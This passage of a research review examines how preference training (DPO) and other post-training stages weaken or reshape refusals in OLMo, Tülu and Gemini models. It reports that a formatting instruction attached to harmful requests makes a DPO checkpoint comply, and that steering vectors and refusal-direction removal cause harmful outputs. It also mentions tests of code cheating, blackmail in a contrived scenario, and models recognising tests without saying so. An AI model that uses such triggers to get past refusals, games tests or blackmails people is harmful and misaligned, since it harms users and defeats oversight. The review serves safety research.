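| Kabir and Tiganj | Maths, other harmful requests, judging harm, reflection | Not compared | Similarity to the original; effect of restoring the refusal direction |
| *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* | More agreement with suggested wrong answers | Sycophancy returns faster | Old probe works somewhat better |

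The reply is right about Kabir and Tiganj's models. An ordinary maths test would have distinguished Llama after SFT from Llama after reinforcement learning. Questions about things that don't exist distinguish both from the third version, which had its refusal direction removed. The first two accepted the false premise at least 97% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the third and 16.0% for the original model. The internal measurements help to explain how the models differ, but behavioural tests are enough to show that they do.

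The reply may also be right for the Qwen1.5 pairs, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Both copies had attack success rates close to zero on plain requests, and a score at the bottom of its scale doesn't measure how close a model is to complying, as in the example with two refusal thresholds. Disguised requests or prefilled harmful openings might have revealed a difference between the copies without retraining, but Yang, Yan and colleagues report no such test.

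*Similar Models Learn Differently* is the best evidence against the reply. Its refusal rates were just under 90%, which left some room for a difference to appear, and the researchers also checked general ability and instruction-following. But they recorded only whether each copy refused, not how probable a refusal was on each prompt. Those probabilities might have shown that one copy's refusals were less secure.

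In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) used three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to show that a model can pass the same static safety tests as its original and still be far more vulnerable to direct intervention. They don't claim that ordinary training produces such models.

Testing a model by training it further is hard to place in this debate, because the training changes the model's internals but the result is a behavioural score. The test matters in practice because developers often add another training stage and users can fine-tune open models. But it requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, and the result depends on the training data. The same two OLMo copies differed by 8.2 points in lost refusals after DPO on UltraFeedback, but by 2.3 points after DPO on Chatbot Arena votes.

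Yang, Yan and colleagues argue that reading a model's internals avoids the need to choose an update and run it. That would be an advantage if the reading predicted how the model would respond to an update, but they have not yet shown that it does. In the OLMo experiment, the refusal-direction probe did not clearly detect a difference that DPO later revealed.

None of these studies applied the test to SFT and DPO models with equal safety scores, the comparison that matters most here. A researcher could train one copy of a model with SFT and another with DPO until both had the same scores on several kinds of safety test, then train both further on the same new examples. If one copy consistently lost its refusals faster, the equal scores would have hidden a difference between the training methods that affects safety.

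## Evidence from released model families and commercial laboratories

Researchers trained most of the models discussed so far only to study them. Assistants built for public use learn from far larger and more varied preference data, so DPO could affect them differently. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes a checkpoint after each stage of training for its OLMo and Tülu models, so anyone can compare the same model before and after DPO.

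### Safety scores after each stage

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table gives safety scores in per cent from *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), where higher is better. The Do-Anything-Now test puts harmful requests from HarmBench inside DAN-style jailbreaks.

| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
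| | Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | WildGuardTest | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| | Do-Anything-Now | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | HarmBench | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| | WildGuardTest | 86.3 | 86.5 | 89.4 |
| | XSTest | 93.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 |

In both Tülu models, DPO left the WildGuardTest score almost unchanged but lowered the Do-Anything-Now score by 19 to 25 points. The Do-Anything-Now test has 300 prompts, so a fall of 19 points is more than five times its standard error. Anyone who looked only at WildGuardTest would have thought that DPO had no effect on safety. Tülu's overall safety score also makes the fall look smaller because it averages several benchmarks. If there were six, a fall of 19 points in one would lower the average by about three.

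The HarmBench score of OLMo 3 32B Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, instead rose by 3.2 points after DPO. A change of that size could easily be due to chance on a test of a few hundred prompts.

Smaller OLMo 3 models did become less safe after DPO. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints gave unsafe answers on two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, so lower is better.

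| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model still gave about twice as many unsafe answers as the SFT checkpoint.

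The effect of reinforcement learning on safety scores depended heavily on what it rewarded. Ai2 also applied it to the base model without SFT or DPO. On SORRY-Bench, the resulting models gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time if trained on following instructions, 35.1% if trained on maths, and 55.7% if trained on general tasks.

### Formatting instructions that weaken refusal in OLMo 2

Safety scores taken after each training stage show when a model became less safe, but not why. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced one loss of refusals in OLMo 2 7B to individual preference pairs. Aranguri works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

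The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B refuses a harmful request with or without an added formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The DPO checkpoint also usually refuses the plain request, but it sometimes complies when a formatting instruction follows. The instruction can be unrelated to the harm, and asking for a reply in formal English also has this effect.

Xiao and Aranguri took 120 requests of this kind from a collection of real chatbot conversations and sampled 100 responses to each. The SFT checkpoint gave almost no harmful responses, but a model trained from it with DPO on the original preference data did so 7.6% of the time. OLMo 2 32B gave harmful responses 25% of the time after DPO.

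GPT-5-mini judged which responses were harmful and agreed with a human annotator on 90.6% of a sample of 500. "Harmful" covers a wide range here. One test request is for something hurtful to yell at one's parents, which is much less serious than a request for instructions for a weapon.

### How activations led to the training data

For a prompt $p$, let $r_0$ be the SFT checkpoint's response and $r_1$ the DPO checkpoint's. Xiao and Aranguri fed both responses to the SFT checkpoint and subtracted one average activation from the other:

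$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0).$$

Here $\bar a$ is the residual stream averaged over the tokens of the response. They computed a similar vector for each preference pair in the training data, again with the SFT checkpoint:

$$v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(p, y_w) - \bar a(p, y_l).$$

If the two vectors have a high cosine similarity, training on that pair should push the model in the direction its behaviour changed.

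They calculated these similarities for random samples of prompts and pairs and grouped the results by how alike they were. Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as longer replies to greetings and about six times as much bold text. Another contained harmful prompts with detailed instructions, which the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. In the matching training pairs, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused.

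Someone still had to read the groups and recognise the problem. The paper presents the behaviour as a discovery of the method, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account of the same work, does not claim that grouping alone would have found the formatting trigger again, because the group mixed prompts with that formatting and ordinary harmful requests.

Both vectors come from the SFT checkpoint. The method uses that one model's activations to describe texts, so it doesn't measure how DPO changed the model's internals. The change it explains was already visible in the responses, and a tester who had thought to add formatting instructions could have found the problem without examining activations.

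To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that produced a harmful response only from the DPO checkpoint, and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the behaviour vectors for these prompts at layer 20. When they added twice this average to the SFT checkpoint's activations, harmful responses to requests with a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%. The change hardly affected responses to harmful requests without one. A single vector was therefore enough to reproduce this side effect of DPO, though it was derived from the DPO checkpoint's own harmful responses.

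They also took the activations for the DPO checkpoint's responses from the DPO checkpoint itself. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96 with the original ones across layers, but adding them produced harmful responses only 19% of the time.

The averaged vector was then used to rank all 378,341 preference pairs. Ai2 had built this dataset by sampling responses from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The best response was labelled preferred, and one chosen at random from the rest was labelled rejected. In the highest-ranked pairs, GPT-4o had typically preferred compliance to refusal, for example choosing a poem mocking a public figure's appearance over a refusal to write one. In the lowest-ranked pairs, it had preferred refusal, in one case to a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The model was therefore trained both to refuse and to comply,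 with no clear relation to how harmful the request was.

### Retraining on edited preferences

Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by removing the highest-ranked pairs, or swapping their preferred and rejected responses, and then repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint. For comparison, they also edited the pairs ranked highest by a gradient-based method, those ranked highest by a language model that judged toxicity, and random pairs. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. With the unedited data, it was 7.6%.

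| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Chance | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activations, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%, and reversing them cut harmful responses by 78%. Removing random pairs had little effect, which is good evidence that the highest-ranked pairs caused much of the harmful behaviour.

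The control for reversal is less clear-cut, because reversing 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful responses by about a third. Some of the 78% reduction therefore probably comes from weakening everything that the preference data taught. Random removal gave results between 6.7% and 8.2%, a wider spread than the margin of error of about half a percentage point on each figure. That margin covers the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, so gaps of about a point between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

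Finding bad pairs did not require activations. The toxicity judge used only the text, and it did better than the activation method when just 3,000 pairs were removed. The activation method was much cheaper, at about $30 for the whole dataset compared with $500 for the judge.

The researchers also removed every pair containing a response from any of four language models that were over-represented among the highest-ranked pairs. Harmful responses fell to 1.2% with one method of choosing the four models. But those models had supplied the preferred response in about 24% of the dataset, so this edit was much larger than the others. The researchers also did not run a control that removed four random models.

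### Did ordinary benchmarks reveal the OLMo 2 problem?

Xiao and Aranguri write that standard safety evaluations miss the behaviour because they test harmful requests without harmless instructions attached. This is plausible because the DPO checkpoint mostly refused the same requests on their own. But Xiao and Aranguri did not test the checkpoint on a standard set of harmful requests. Their other evaluations covered maths, instruction-following and needless refusals on XSTest.

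On XSTest, DPO reduced needless refusals from 14.4% to 6.8%, which looks like an improvement on its own. Removing the 30,000 pairs raised the rate to 9.2%, and reversing them raised it to 11.2%, so the edits that made the model refuse more harmful requests may also have made it refuse more harmless ones. Accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems stayed at about 73% after removal but fell to 68% after reversal.

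Using the same grouping method, Xiao and Aranguri found signs that OLMo 3 7B had become vulnerable to harmful role-play. When they reran the prompts from that group, 39.3% of the SFT checkpoint's responses and 70.0% of the DPO checkpoint's were harmful. Because they had chosen the prompts from a group where the two checkpoints behaved differently, the gap would probably be smaller on a fresh set of role-play prompts.

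### Predicting the loss of refusals in OLMo 3

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such problems before DPO rather than after. They worked mainly with Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OLMo 3's SFT data, trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, and identified which features appeared more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

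Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* identifies preference pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after DPO. In one example, a user asks how to illegally modify a handgun, supposedly for a thriller. The model refused before DPO and tried to comply afterwards.

The predicted changes in features accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). The researchers measured those changes on responses to prompts from Dolci itself, so the figure mainly shows that DPO taught the model to write more like the preferred responses to prompts of the same kind. Predictions of how features would change on particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). Goodfire is building the method into a product, which gives it a reason to present the results favourably.

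Standard benchmarks did reveal the problem in this case. Bhalla and colleagues found that two OLMo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion) refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. The largest model was trained on Tülu 3's preference data. All four also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO again shifted the overall balance between refusing and answering.

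The loss of refusals is not an unavoidable effect of comparing responses. Bhalla and colleagues changed the reward implied by DPO to

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures from the activations how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. With this correction, the models refused more harmful requests and kept much of what DPO had added to their general ability. Together with the retraining of OLMo 2, this suggests that the preferences in the data did more of the damage than the form of the loss.

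In another correction, they tried to strengthen refusal by steering the model towards it while DPO trained on the preferred responses. Afterwards, adding the original refusal direction had less effect on the model. A direction recomputed from the new checkpoint was also weaker than expected, but the shortfall was smaller. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal this internal change, which would matter to a developer who planned to use steering as a safeguard.

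Some changes in behaviour were too specific for general tests to detect. Scores on standard sycophancy benchmarks barely moved after DPO, but the model praised users more when they asked speculative or nonsensical physics questions. It also became more willing to write fan fiction in which a character passes gas in a pond and kills the fish. Such groups of prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

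### OLMo's expressed values

Training can also change what a model emphasises when it does answer. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks this in OLMo 3 7B Instruct from the base model to the end of reinforcement learning. The test contains 43,960 queries, each involving a conflict between two of 265 values. A judge model rates from 0 to 6 how far the response favours each value, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a score for every value.

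The scores changed most during the SFT stage for the Instruct model and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Values related to safety, such as "trauma responsiveness", tended to rise during SFT and fall during DPO, while others, such as "luxury", moved the opposite way. Reinforcement learning may have had a small effect because its rewards depended only on answers that a program could check.

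A change in values is hard to separate from a change in refusals. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the response that most favours the value is usually a refusal. If a model refuses less often, its responses will seem to favour that value less, whatever the reason for the drop in refusals. According to a summary by MATS, the research programme that hosted the work, most of the change during DPO came from a lower tendency to refuse.

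The project therefore built a second test from queries that rarely provoke refusals. On this test, the changes in values were still related to refusal, but less closely. DPO may have reduced some broader form of caution, or the second test may not have completely removed the influence of refusals. Either way, the 265 value scores contain much less information than 265 independent measurements would.

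Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, could predict the changes from DPO in advance. They compared activations for the preferred and rejected responses with a vector for each value. The predicted order of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual order. As in the OLMo 2 case, the activations helped to predict what the model would learn from the data, but they did not show whether DPO had changed how the model represents any of those values.

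### Gemini after SFT alone

Commercial developers can compare training stages in much larger models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 post by a Google DeepMind interpretability team, concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through pretraining only and trained them on Gemini's SFT data. It then compared them with the production versions. The tests covered:

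- unsafe answers to harmful prompts and needless refusals of harmless ones
- decisions in dilemmas designed to provoke misaligned choices
- cheating on a programming task that rewards fast code
- unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts

The two versions scored very similarly across the tests. The team had not expected this and warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for later versions of Gemini.

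One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence about what the method could do. The same reader thought the dilemmas might not measure the properties that reinforcement learning affects. Others asked whether the experiment used exactly the same SFT data and settings as production, and how the models scored after pretraining alone. Without the pretraining scores, the experiment can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining.

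Another reader asked what the team counts as SFT. Developers sometimes train a model to imitate the responses of another model that was given special instructions. If Gemini's SFT data include responses from models already trained with reinforcement learning or preference fine-tuning, SFT could pass on what those models learned. Much of production Gemini's safety might then come from preferences, even if Gemini's own training after SFT added little.

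The result also can't show that later training left Gemini's internals unchanged. The OLMo copies illustrate this, since they scored alike after SFT but diverged under DPO.

One measure was whether the models recognised that they were being tested, which a judge model decided by reading their text. This score counts only the cases in which a model mentions being tested. A model could represent a conversation as a test without mentioning it, much as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B denied an injected concept that its later layers had registered. Comparing activations on the same test prompts before and after the later training stages would help show whether those stages changed the recognition itself or only how often the model wrote about it.

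*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing bad examples from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly as a remedy for unwanted behaviour that SFT may have caused. The post studies three traits that the SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

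Filtering worked much better in OLMo 2, perhaps because individual preference pairs there rewarded the exact behaviour the researchers wanted to remove. Bhalla and colleagues had less success with fan fiction about questionable subjects. They removed matching examples from the DPO data, but DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found many more such examples in OLMo's SFT data, which suggests that DPO can amplify behaviour that SFT introduced.

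### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Google can repeat the Gemini comparison, because the pretrained model, the SFT data and the SFT-only checkpoint aren't public. The post also leaves out what the later stages rewarded, so readers can't tell how much of that training used comparisons between responses. Outsiders can test the production model's behaviour, but they can't measure its activations or work out which stage produced them.

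The OLMo studies were possible because outsiders could edit the data and rerun the training. Ai2 (2026) publishes the individual preferred and rejected responses, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. Xiao and Aranguri say that no other recent, competitive family of open models comes with all of these. This limits how far the results extend. OLMo and Tülu also have the same developer, so a fall in safety after DPO in both families is weaker evidence of a general effect than it would be if the two developers were unrelated.

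The OLMo 2 preference data also came from a pool of 20 language models. DPO might not weaken refusals at all if the responses came from the model being trained and were graded more consistently. Developers of closed models may use such data, but outsiders usually can't find out.

Even for OLMo, comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints does not isolate the effect of the preference objective, because both the data and the loss change between them. Macar and colleagues separated the two in their introspection experiments by also training the SFT checkpoint further with SFT on only the preferred responses. The same control on the OLMo 2 data would show whether SFT on the compliant responses weakens refusal as much as DPO does.
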